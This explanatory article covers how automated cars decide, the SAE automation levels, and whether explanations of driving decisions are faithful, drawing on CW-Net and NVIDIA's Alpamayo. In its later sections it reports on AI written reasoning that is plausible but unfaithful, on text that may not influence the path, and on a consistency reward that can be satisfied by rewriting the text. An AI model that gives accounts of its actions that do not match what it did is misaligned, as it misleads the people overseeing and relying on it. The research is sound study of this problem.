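# Explanation, robustness and human control in automated driving

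## How an automated car decides and what people still do

In automated driving, hardware and software do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle for a sustained period. The term covers cars that steer and keep their distance on a motorway while the owner watches, as well as taxis that cross a city with nobody at the wheel. It excludes emergency braking, which acts only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Increasingly, learned models choose the manoeuvres. Engineers train these models on large amounts of recorded or simulated driving instead of writing out rules, so nobody can look up in the code why a car steered left. People are still involved, some behind the wheel and others in offices many kilometres away.

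### One decision, from camera to steering wheel

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a row of cones closes that lane 150 metres ahead. The car will reach the first cone in a little over five seconds. Modular driving software, which is the older kind and the easier to describe, handles this in four stages, with the result of each stage passed to the next.

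Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene. The readings come from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The description should list each cone with its position and a degree of confidence. It should also record that the cones form a barrier, since a tapering row means something different from a single cone that fell off a lorry.

The prediction stage estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. For example, a van close behind in the next lane may hold its speed or brake to open a gap, and it assigns a probability to each.

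Then comes the planner, the part of the software that chooses the path and speed the car will follow. A common method is to generate many candidate paths, throw out those the car cannot physically drive, and give each remaining path a cost. The cheapest path wins. A much simplified cost for the coned lane could be:

cost = 10 × H + w × p × C

H is the estimated danger from other traffic along the path, between 0 and 1. C is 1 if the path enters the coned lane and 0 if it stays out. The perception system estimates the probability p that the lane is closed, and w is the weight the software gives to staying out of closed lanes. With invented H values of 0.3 for merging, 0.5 for braking hard and 0.05 for driving on, the costs are as follows.

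| Candidate path | Cones recognised, high weight (p = 1, w = 5) | Cones recognised, low weight (p = 1, w = 2) | Cones mostly missed (p = 0.3, w = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge left, ahead of the van | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Brake hard and stop before the cones | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Drive on between the cones | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The last stage, control, converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake or motor commands many times a second, and corrects for things like wind and slope.

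The car merges when the weight is high and it recognises the cones. In the other two cases it drives into the closed lane. The planner's priorities were wrong in one and the perception system failed to detect the closure in the other, but a bystander would see the same manoeuvre.

A similar failure occurred in 2026, when Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, recalled its fifth-generation driving system after cars entered closed freeway construction zones. The recall affected 3,871 units, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). The incidents occurred in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In six of them, all in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs'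 *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or": "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failure to recognise the construction zone. The first is the planner's error in the table, and the second is the perception error. They need different repairs, so an engineer needs a way to tell which occurred.

### Three designs and what each leaves open to inspection

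A modular system makes that fairly easy. Its stages exchange results in a form people can read, and if the car stored them, an engineer can check whether the cones were on the object list and what score each path got. But the perception stage is usually a neural network itself, so the record may show that the cones got a low confidence without showing why. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, a survey by Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), treats error propagation, in which a mistake in one module becomes the starting point of the next, as the central safety problem of modular software. The countermeasures it reviews include redundant sensors and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has a stated property.

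An end-to-end model replaces most or all of the chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Engineers often train it to imitate recorded human driving. This lets training adjust the whole system towards good driving, and no detail is lost in handovers between stages. But such a network need not keep a list of cones, so there may be no clear answer inside the model to whether it missed the closure or registered it but gave other factors more weight. Wang and colleagues identify lack of transparency as the safety problem with these models and discuss partial remedies, such as having the model also produce a cost map, which shows which patches of road it scores as bad. Engineers can also test the model from outside, for example by deleting the cones from the recorded images and checking whether the path changes.

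Carmakers are adopting this design despite the difficulty. Volkswagen and the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics are building a single model for China that will handle driving end to end. Customer cars that let the driver stop watching the road are planned for the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026).

The newest design is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path. For the closed lane, it might write that cones block the right lane and that the car should merge behind the van. Its builders hope that general knowledge learned from text and pictures will help with rare scenes that driving data hardly cover. Language models can also do just part of the job. Fourati, Jaafar and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, match them to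 the separate tasks of perception, prediction, planning and control. They expect vision-language models to make decisions more transparent, but their list of open challenges includes hallucination, meaning fluent output that the input does not support. The text is easier to read than a cost map, but separate tests are needed to check whether it matches what produced the path.

### The driving task and where it ends

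The driving task, part of which people may still do in an automated car, is usually defined using J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The international standards body ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Both call the task the "dynamic driving task". It includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, such as a row of cones, but not choosing whether, when and where to travel. An automated driving system is hardware and software that together can perform this entire task on a sustained basis, even if only under stated conditions.

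Those conditions are called the operational design domain, and they include the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the system is meant to drive. The domain can be narrow. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's Personal Pilot let the driver attend to other things, but only on motorways with physically separated lanes and at up to 60 km/h. A company can also shrink the domain later, as Waymo in effect did when it restricted freeway driving in response to the construction-zone incidents.

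When a trip reaches the edge of the domain or a part fails, the response is called the fallback. In an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016) defined it as either continuing the driving task or achieving a minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state a vehicle reaches when the trip cannot safely go on. According to a note to that definition, driving and performing the fallback are separate abilities, and a system may have the first without the second. For example, a system may be able to drive on a dry motorway but have no safe way of coping when a sensor fails.

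### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The levels that matter most here are 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must notice a failure and who must act on it.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". If the software misses the cones, the driver is supposed to see them.

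At Level 3, the system must detect when it is failing or leaving its domain and issue a takeover request, and the person must act on that request. The person may look away until the request comes, but is still supposed to feel obvious mechanical faults, such as a broken suspension part, and respond to them without being prompted.

At Level 4 the system must do both, and has to reach a minimal risk condition without help from anyone in the car.

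The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is not entirely clear-cut. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3 and for some alerts to people in the vehicle at Level 4. At Level 3, for instance, the car may stop in its lane if the person fails to respond. The key difference is whether safety depends on the person's response. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* separates trips where you must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips where you must do so to reach your destination, and where missing the prompt only delays your arrival.

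The levels describe the role that the designers assigned to a person, regardless of what the person is actually doing. In an example from ISO/SAE, a driver who neglects the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. A level also belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next village.

The cones example also shows a weakness of Level 3. The system can request a takeover only if it detects a problem. If its perception has missed the closure, it may not make a request, and the only person who could step in is allowed to be reading. A failure that comes without a warning from the system is called a silent failure. At Level 2, the driver would at least be required to watch the road.

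### What is on the road in late 2026

Level 2 is the mass-market level of automation. By July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had it, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). It is also getting cheaper. Walford (2026) writes in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Ford plans to put a hands-free system in an electric pickup priced at $28,350.

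Level 3 automation has retreated in Europe and the United States. Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot in January 2026, and BMW followed in February. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* describes Drive Pilot as the only system of its kind in American private cars. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that both companies turned to supervised systems, and that BMW's already has an approval that gives it access to 60 countries. The narrow range of conditions in which the Level 3 systems worked seems to have been much of the trouble. S&P Global (2026) notes that buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for something of limited use that regularly switched itself off. Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that General Motors, by contrast, plans an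 eyes-off system for that car.

China is moving towards Level 3, so far mostly through pilots and tests. The government approved its first two models in December 2025. By mid-October 2026, a fleet of one of them, the Arcfox Alpha S, had covered more than 150,000 km on designated routes such as the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport, which is a short distance for judging rare failures. Mandatory safety standards for Levels 3 and 4 came in August 2026 (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). The carmaker BYD now has permission to test at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026), and Changan, another carmaker, expects mass production in 2027 (Gasgoo, *Zhao Fei*, 2026).

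Level 4 reaches the public mainly as robotaxis. Waymo's service covered 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The fleet has roughly 4,000 cars, and Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) notes that such growth also requires teleoperators. The industry uses this term loosely for remote staff in two quite different jobs, which the table below separates.

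| Role | What the person has to do | Where to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Watch the road and correct the system at any moment (Level 2) | Cars with Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro or Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
| Fallback-ready user | Resume driving when asked; may look away until then (Level 3) | The Arcfox Alpha S pilot in China |
| Test safety driver | Watch a system still in development and step in before an error does harm | Road tests of unfinished systems, such as BYD's and Volkswagen's Level 3 programmes |
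| Remote assistant | Answer questions or propose a path from a distance while the car keeps driving itself | Waymo's remote staff |
| Remote driver | Steer and brake from a distance | Vay, which began delivering rental cars this way in Las Vegas in 2024 |
| Passenger | Nothing | Waymo's robotaxis, or the driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip |

A test safety driver and a supervising driver use their eyes and hands in much the same way, but the test driver is a trained employee and the supervising driver is a car owner. Passengers have no duties, but the car's driving still affects them. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) mentions riders who experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes.

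Carmakers and fleet operators ask people to correct decisions they cannot inspect. Anyone who offers a remedy, such as an explanation on a screen or a helper in a control room, has to show that it works.

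## What makes an explanation of a driving decision true

Waymo's recall notice gave two possible causes for the same manoeuvre. The car may have missed a closure, or it may have prioritised the wrong thing. Both sound reasonable, so a passenger would probably accept either explanation even if it were false.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a driving decision is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, points out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, "A lorry hid the cones" could convince everybody and be false. At the opposite extreme, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a record of every calculation behind an output would be perfectly faithful but no use to anyone.

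Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful do the most harm, because few people look for mistakes in an account that makes sense. Such explanations may lead users to trust a hazardous model or abandon a reliable one.

A Berkeley thesis, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, distinguishes two ways of producing an explanation. An introspective explanation is drawn from the driving network's internal workings. A rationalization starts from the network's output and supplies a reason that fits, much as a bystander would. That reason may be correct, but the way it is produced doesn't ensure that it is.

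Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so it is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to that reasoning. They rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

An explanation can also be faithful when the planner's reason was bad. If a planner brakes because of a mailbox and the explanation cites the mailbox, the explanation is true even though the planner is faulty. Engineers could use many more explanations like this to find such faults.

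*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), lists several groups who need explanations: developers, to find malfunctions; users, to match their trust to what the car can do; and insurers and regulators, to trace a decision when they assess liability. These people differ in how much time they have and how much they can check. An engineer can replay a recording for days and work with a heat map that nobody else could read. A safety driver has a second or two and mainly wants to know what the car will do next, so a short phrase is better than a heat map. A robotaxi passenger cannot correct anything and may only want to know whether a sudden stop is a reason to worry. Passengers also cannot check the explanation, which makes it tempting to give them a soothing one.

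*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes regulators and consumers who want to establish whether a car's bad decision caused an accident. For that purpose, a record from the moment of the decision is more useful than a reason that another model writes afterwards.

### Heat maps of the camera image

Many methods work after the fact, on a finished model and a decision it has already produced. Gradient saliency is among the simplest. The engineer runs the model on a camera image and notes the output, say the steering angle. Software then calculates how much that angle would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker:

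saliency of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the steering angle and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The calculation needs one backward pass through the network, like those used in training. Colouring each pixel by the result gives a heat map.

But a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. A network may detect a row of cones so strongly that making them slightly paler doesn't change its output. Their saliency is then close to zero, even though deleting them would make the car drive straight on. Integrated Gradients catches such cases by adding up the gradients as a blank image is gradually changed into the real one, but the result depends on which blank image is chosen. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies this method to the path planned by a vision-language-action model, across seven camera views, in one left turn by day and one by night. In one view, the saliency map for a newer version of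 the model shows a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly than the map for the older version. The paper presents this only as a qualitative difference that "may indicate" an additional cue.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) supports that caution with two tests of saliency methods. The first replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and the second trained networks on data with scrambled labels. Both changes leave the network with nothing sensible to explain, so the maps should change, but for several methods they barely did. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed, and that the others could trace a neat handwritten zero for a network that recognised digits no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, which needs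 no trained model. On a road scene, a plain edge detector would highlight much the same cars, kerbs and lane markings as a saliency map that looks like a careful driver's gaze.

Attention maps seem to avoid this problem because they come from numbers that the network really uses. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a network that steers from a single front camera. It divides each image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells and describes each cell with 64 numbers. For each cell i it computes a score sᵢ from the cell's contents and a memory of earlier frames, and then converts the scores into weights:

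αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The 200 weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight before it works out the steering, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The attention map is these weights laid over the image.

A high attention weight shows that a cell's contents went forward to the later layers, but those layers may not use them. Kim and Canny tested this by grouping the highlighted areas into blobs, blacking out one blob at a time and rerunning the network to see whether its output changed. They found that 62 percent of the blobs were spurious in one set of recordings and 58 percent in another. They argue that attention has to pick out everything that might matter, including bushes in places where road signs often stand, and that later layers then select what is relevant. Removing the spurious blobs made the map simpler and more faithful.

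An attention map can be hard to interpret even when it has an obvious gap. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes maps that leave out cues that should matter, such as what a driver would see by looking both ways before a right turn. Either the driving model has not learned to use the cue, or the attention map cannot explain the situation, and these problems need different repairs. Attention is even harder to interpret in newer planners, because they have many components and the attention inside them may have little to do with what the cameras show. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) therefore divides the images from several cameras into small regions and tests how sets of regions affect the planned path.

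### Removing objects and changing the scene

Blacking out a blob is a small experiment on the model, and the same idea works better with whole objects. Many end-to-end planners keep an internal list of the road users they have detected. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, measure the influence of object i by deleting it from that list and planning again:

rᵢ = ‖ f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e) ‖

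Q is the list, e is the car's own state, and f is the planned path. The bars stand for the distance between the two paths. If deleting the van changes the path but deleting a tree does not, the van influenced the path and the tree did not.

Deleting one object at a time can mislead when either of two objects would have been enough to cause the decision. Two invented planners approach a closed lane marked by cones and a sign. The table shows how much each planner slows down, in km/h, depending on what it detects.

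| Detected | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Cones only | 20 | 10 |
| Sign only | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

Deleting either the cones or the sign doesn't change planner A's decision, because the other is still there. The one-at-a-time test therefore gives each an influence of zero, even though they were the planner's only reasons for slowing down.

Shapley values, which the popular software SHAP estimates, deal with this by giving each feature a weighted average of what it adds to every possible combination of the other features. For planner A, the cones add 20 when they come first and 0 when the sign is already there, so their value is 10. The sign also gets 10, and the two values add up to the full 20.

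Planner B gets the same values, 10 and 10, although it works differently. If dirt covers the sign, planner A still slows down fully, while planner B slows down only half as much. Averaging over combinations hides this difference, which an engineer worried about dirty signs would want to know. Thirty objects form more than a billion combinations, so the software has to sample or take shortcuts. Someone also has to decide what an absent object looks like, because a black patch looks unlike an empty road and a network may react to the patch itself.

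Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change to the scene that would change the car's action, such as "Without the three nearest cones, the car would have stayed in its lane." People find this form easy to follow, and an engineer can check it by editing the recording and running the planner again. But which change is smallest depends on how one measures change. If change is measured in pixels, the smallest may be a faint pattern that no person can see. Restricting the search to whole objects gives explanations that people can use, but it misses anything that is not an object, such as glare. Several changes may also be equally small, and reporting one of them can suggest that it was the only cause.

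Computing time limits how a car could use such methods while driving. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate which objects are relevant to the car's driving, and proposes using maps of these estimates to direct computing to the parts of the road that matter. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object on a single processor, so a map built from about 1,100 possible objects takes about a second. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in that time, so a driver would see an explanation of a scene that has already changed.

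### When a model has learned the wrong cause

A planner that learns by imitation is trained on recordings of what human drivers saw and did, but the recordings don't show which parts of the scene the driver was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which the camera view includes a dashboard lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly from the lamp alone. When the network drives by itself, the lamp stays off until it brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian. This error of learning a by-product of an action as its cause is called causal confusion.

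The same problem can occur without a lamp. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a model that received the car's recent positions with one that did not. The model with the extra information predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance and had more collisions, 6.49 on average against 3.38. Results varied widely between runs, but the direction of the difference fits the theory. A car's recent motion shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers in the recordings usually repeat their last action.

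*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists two well-known forms of causal confusion. In the inertia problem, a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. The paper calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reviews several of the remedies tried in driving, including randomly withholding the car's past motion during training and letting the model practise in a simulation that responds to its actions. No fix for one form has been shown to work for another.

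Causal confusion is a hard case for explanations because the true cause and the false one appear together in almost every recording. The pedestrian is in the picture whenever the lamp is lit. A heat map that highlights both will satisfy most viewers, who notice the pedestrian and ignore the lamp. The important test is to switch off the lamp in the image and leave the pedestrian in place. A heat map may not help at all with the inertia problem, because the speed reading that keeps the car still is not in the picture. Attention weights such as Kim and Canny's always add up to 1, so the map would highlight some part of the street anyway.

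Recordings alone generally don't show whether something causes a driving decision or merely accompanies it, so de Haan and colleagues let the model act. They train one network that takes, along with its inputs, a list of the inputs it may use. During training, they pick this list at random from the 2ⁿ possible lists for n inputs. They then have the network drive with different lists and keep the one that gives the best driving. Alternatively, they choose a list by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between lists. These methods are practical in a simulator or with an expert willing to answer many questions, but testing an unfinished car among pedestrians would be unsafe.

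Guo and colleagues try to audit a finished planner without either. They compare each object's influence with a rough physical estimate of whether it could matter, based on whether it is in the car's way, how soon the two could collide, and what kind of object it is. They flag objects with high influence but low physical relevance. To test the method against known answers, they built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two planted faults, braking for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunshine. Using influence alone found 92 percent of the planted faults, but only 34 percent of the flags were correct, because a planner also depends heavily on the cars it should brake for. With the physical estimate added, 95 percent of the flags were correct and the method still found 89 percent of the faults.

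They then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 frames of real driving. On average, a relevant road user had about nine times as much influence as an irrelevant one. Yet the most influential irrelevant object in each frame shifted the path about as much as an average relevant one, 0.048 against 0.046. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares the highest of many small numbers with an average. The physical estimate of relevance is also a rule of thumb. It treats a roadside warning sign as irrelevant because the sign poses no collision risk, so a planner that responded to one would appear to be making a mistake. The method does give engineers a short list of objects to delete or move in a proper test.

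### A planner that has to go through named concepts

Some researchers train the explanation along with the driving. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which one part picks among four actions, such as stopping or turning left. Another part receives that decision and picks from 21 reasons, such as a red light or a pedestrian. The paper measures how often both the action and the reason match human labels, which tests whether the explanation is plausible. The reason cannot have produced the decision, because the network picks the reason afterwards.

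In a concept bottleneck, the network must first score the scene on concepts that people have named, then compute its decision from those scores. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* applied this design to predicting control commands. The most thorough test on a real car used the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in Nature in September 2026.

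They started with a planner that had learned from human driving what makes a path good. It examines many candidate paths and picks one by this rule:

chosen path = argmax R(E(h, path))

"Argmax" means the candidate for which the value is highest. E, the encoder, is the bulk of the network. It takes the scene information h and one candidate path and turns them into a long row of numbers that mean nothing to a person. R turns that row into a single reward. CW-Net puts a concept classifier, C, between the two and replaces the final step:

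chosen path = argmax R′(C(E(h, path)))

The classifier produces scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The new reward function R′ receives only these scores, so anything that affects the choice has to pass through them. The encoder is frozen, meaning that it keeps its existing weights, so only the classifier C and R′ need training. The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million example scenes with labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also designed the module to reproduce the original planner's choices, so that adding explanations would not make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the difference in driving performance stayed below 1 percent.

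### What happened on the test track

The team put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver on a private track. They used an earlier experimental planner with known gaps, which suited the test because a planner without gaps would have revealed little. The situations involved parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist. The driver's first guess about the robotaxi was wrong in the situations with the cone and the cyclist.

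The car stopped repeatedly near a cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. This counterfactual test with a real object ruled out the driver's explanation. The evidence that the car was stopping for a phantom vehicle is the concept score. Researchers could test that explanation too by setting the score to zero in the software and checking whether the planner then makes the car drive on.

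The car also stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed it had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, so the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate backup system had overruled it and braked. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. The stop looked like good driving, so the driver would have had no reason to doubt it without the concept score.

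Two online studies tested whether explanations help people predict what the car will do. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed data from 99 participants and compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. In both studies, people predicted the car's behaviour better when they saw the concepts, and in the larger study this was also true during surprising events. A person was driving the car in the scenes from public roads, so those scenes do not show CW-Net driving in traffic.

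### How far the claim of faithfulness goes

Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" and contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate. He is right about the structure, because R′ takes only the concept scores as input. Two candidate paths with the same scores therefore get the same reward, whatever else differs between them. A heat map or a label attached afterwards doesn't guarantee this.

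The guarantee covers only the planner, however, and other systems in the car can also brake. Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". His own team's cyclist test is a counterexample, because the backup system braked the car. The low score correctly indicated that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, but the researchers needed a separate analysis to find out what had stopped the car.

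MIT News writes that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But the paper's supplementary results contain classification errors, according to The Rundown, so "approaching stopped vehicle" on the display does not establish that a stopped vehicle is there. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for rare concepts. If a cyclist is close by in 20 of 1,000 scenes, a classifier that always answers "no cyclist" is right 98 percent of the time but misses every cyclist. A safety driver would need to know how many real cyclists the classifier misses and how many of its alarms are false.

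A false alarm can have two causes. The encoder may represent something like a stopped vehicle where there is none, in which case the display accurately reflects the planner's mistake. The team interprets the phantom vehicle beside the cone this way. Or the encoder may represent something else, perhaps a narrowing of the road, which the classifier mislabels. The car's choice still depends on the score, but the display gives the wrong reason for it. Running the original planner past the same spot would help distinguish the two. If it stops there too, the fault was probably in the planner before anyone added the concepts.

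Concept bottlenecks are also prone to leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its label does not mention. For example, "close to cyclist" might score 0.61 on wet roads and 0.64 on dry ones. A person would read both as "probably close to a cyclist", but the reward function can use the difference to distinguish wet roads from dry. The decision then depends partly on the weather, even though the display shows no weather concept. Leakage can occur even if the classifier trains only on correct labels. The risk grows if the classifier and reward function train together, because any extra information in the scores then helps to imitate the original planner.

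Scores for named concepts were enough to keep the driving almost as good, even though some of the scores were wrong. Perhaps the concepts were well chosen and routine driving does not require much more, but leakage would produce the same result. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 and measuring how much worse the car drives would give some idea of how much it relies on the decimals. Another check is to raise one score by hand, such as "close to cyclist", and see whether the planner chooses a path that gives a cyclist more room.

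The studies with people measured whether participants understood and predicted the car, but nobody in the online studies had to brake. A better prediction helps a safety driver only if it comes early enough to act on. The project page, as reported by The Rundown, acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and describes CW-Net as a proof of concept for one type of planner in a limited number of situations. The driver who became warier of the cyclist is the best sign so far that such a display can change what a person does at the wheel, but this was one driver on a closed track, with a backup system that braked every time.

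## Whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its driving

In the Concept-Wrapper Network, anything that affects the choice of path has to pass through the named concepts. A vision-language-action model usually has no such bottleneck, because the part that produces the path can use the camera images as well as the written text. A passenger who reads "slow down for the pedestrian" as the car slows will naturally assume the text gives the reason. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) warn that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

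### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

Many tests of this problem use Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA that anyone can download. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design, which has two main parts.

The reasoning backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on questions about physical situations, including driving. It takes in the car's recent motion and images from several cameras, then writes a short text saying, for example, that the car should slow down because the light ahead is red.

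The action expert, a smaller network, produces the path. It works by diffusion, the method behind many image generators, which starts from random numbers and corrects them in small steps. Here the numbers are the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. Each step follows this rule:

new plan = old plan + δ × v(old plan, scene, text)

The function v is the network's estimate of how the plan should change, and δ is the step size. With δ = 0.1, it takes ten steps to turn noise into a finished plan, and simple equations of motion then convert the plan into positions for the next 6.4 seconds. In NVIDIA's timing test, which used five larger steps, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds, including 70 milliseconds for the text.

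The function v receives both the scene and the text, but a network with this design could learn to ignore the text and plan from the images alone. The design therefore does not show how much the text affects the plan.

### Training the text and the path to agree

NVIDIA created its Chain of Causation training data to fix two faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Many of those explanations were vague, such as "be cautious". Others cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted, because the people writing them had seen the whole clip. NVIDIA's annotators first watch only the two seconds before a decision and list what might affect it. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the driver's decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list, and write a sentence linking it to the causes they listed. A language model labels most of the data in a similar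 way, and people verify about a tenth. The dataset contains 700,000 video segments with explanations, but the explanations are still outsiders' accounts of why a human driver acted.

The model first learns to imitate this data. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model makes its own attempts and software scores them. One reward grades the text against the reference explanation. Another checks consistency. Software translates the path into simple actions such as "steer left", works out the intended behaviour from the text, and gives 1 point if the two match in both steering and speed, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports these results for different combinations of rewards:

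| Training | Text quality (0 to 5) | Consistency (0 to 1) | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for text quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for text quality, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the text improved the text but made it match the driving less well. The consistency reward corrected this, but a model can earn that reward either by changing the path to fit the text or by changing the text to fit the path, and only the first gives the text more influence. NVIDIA measured these gains on a version with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas the public Alpamayo 1.5 has ten billion.

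NVIDIA also compared models that write explanations with a model trained only to produce paths. In difficult scenes, the explanations cut the path error by about 12 percent, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. In 75 scenarios in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what it meets next, the car left the road in 11 percent of runs with explanations and 17 percent without. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

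These gains show that learning to explain can help a model drive. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. For instance, learning to name hazards might help the backbone recognise them in images, and the action expert would benefit from that even if it didn't use the written reasoning.

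Researchers have tested Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, more than any other version. The results below do not cover Alpamayo 2 Super, from August 2026, which is the newest release listed in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026).

### Three questions about one sentence

A driving model's written reasoning can be judged on truth, consistency and influence. When a model writes "Merge left because cones block the right lane," the reasoning is true if cones block that lane, consistent if the model's path merges left, and influential if it helped produce the path. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

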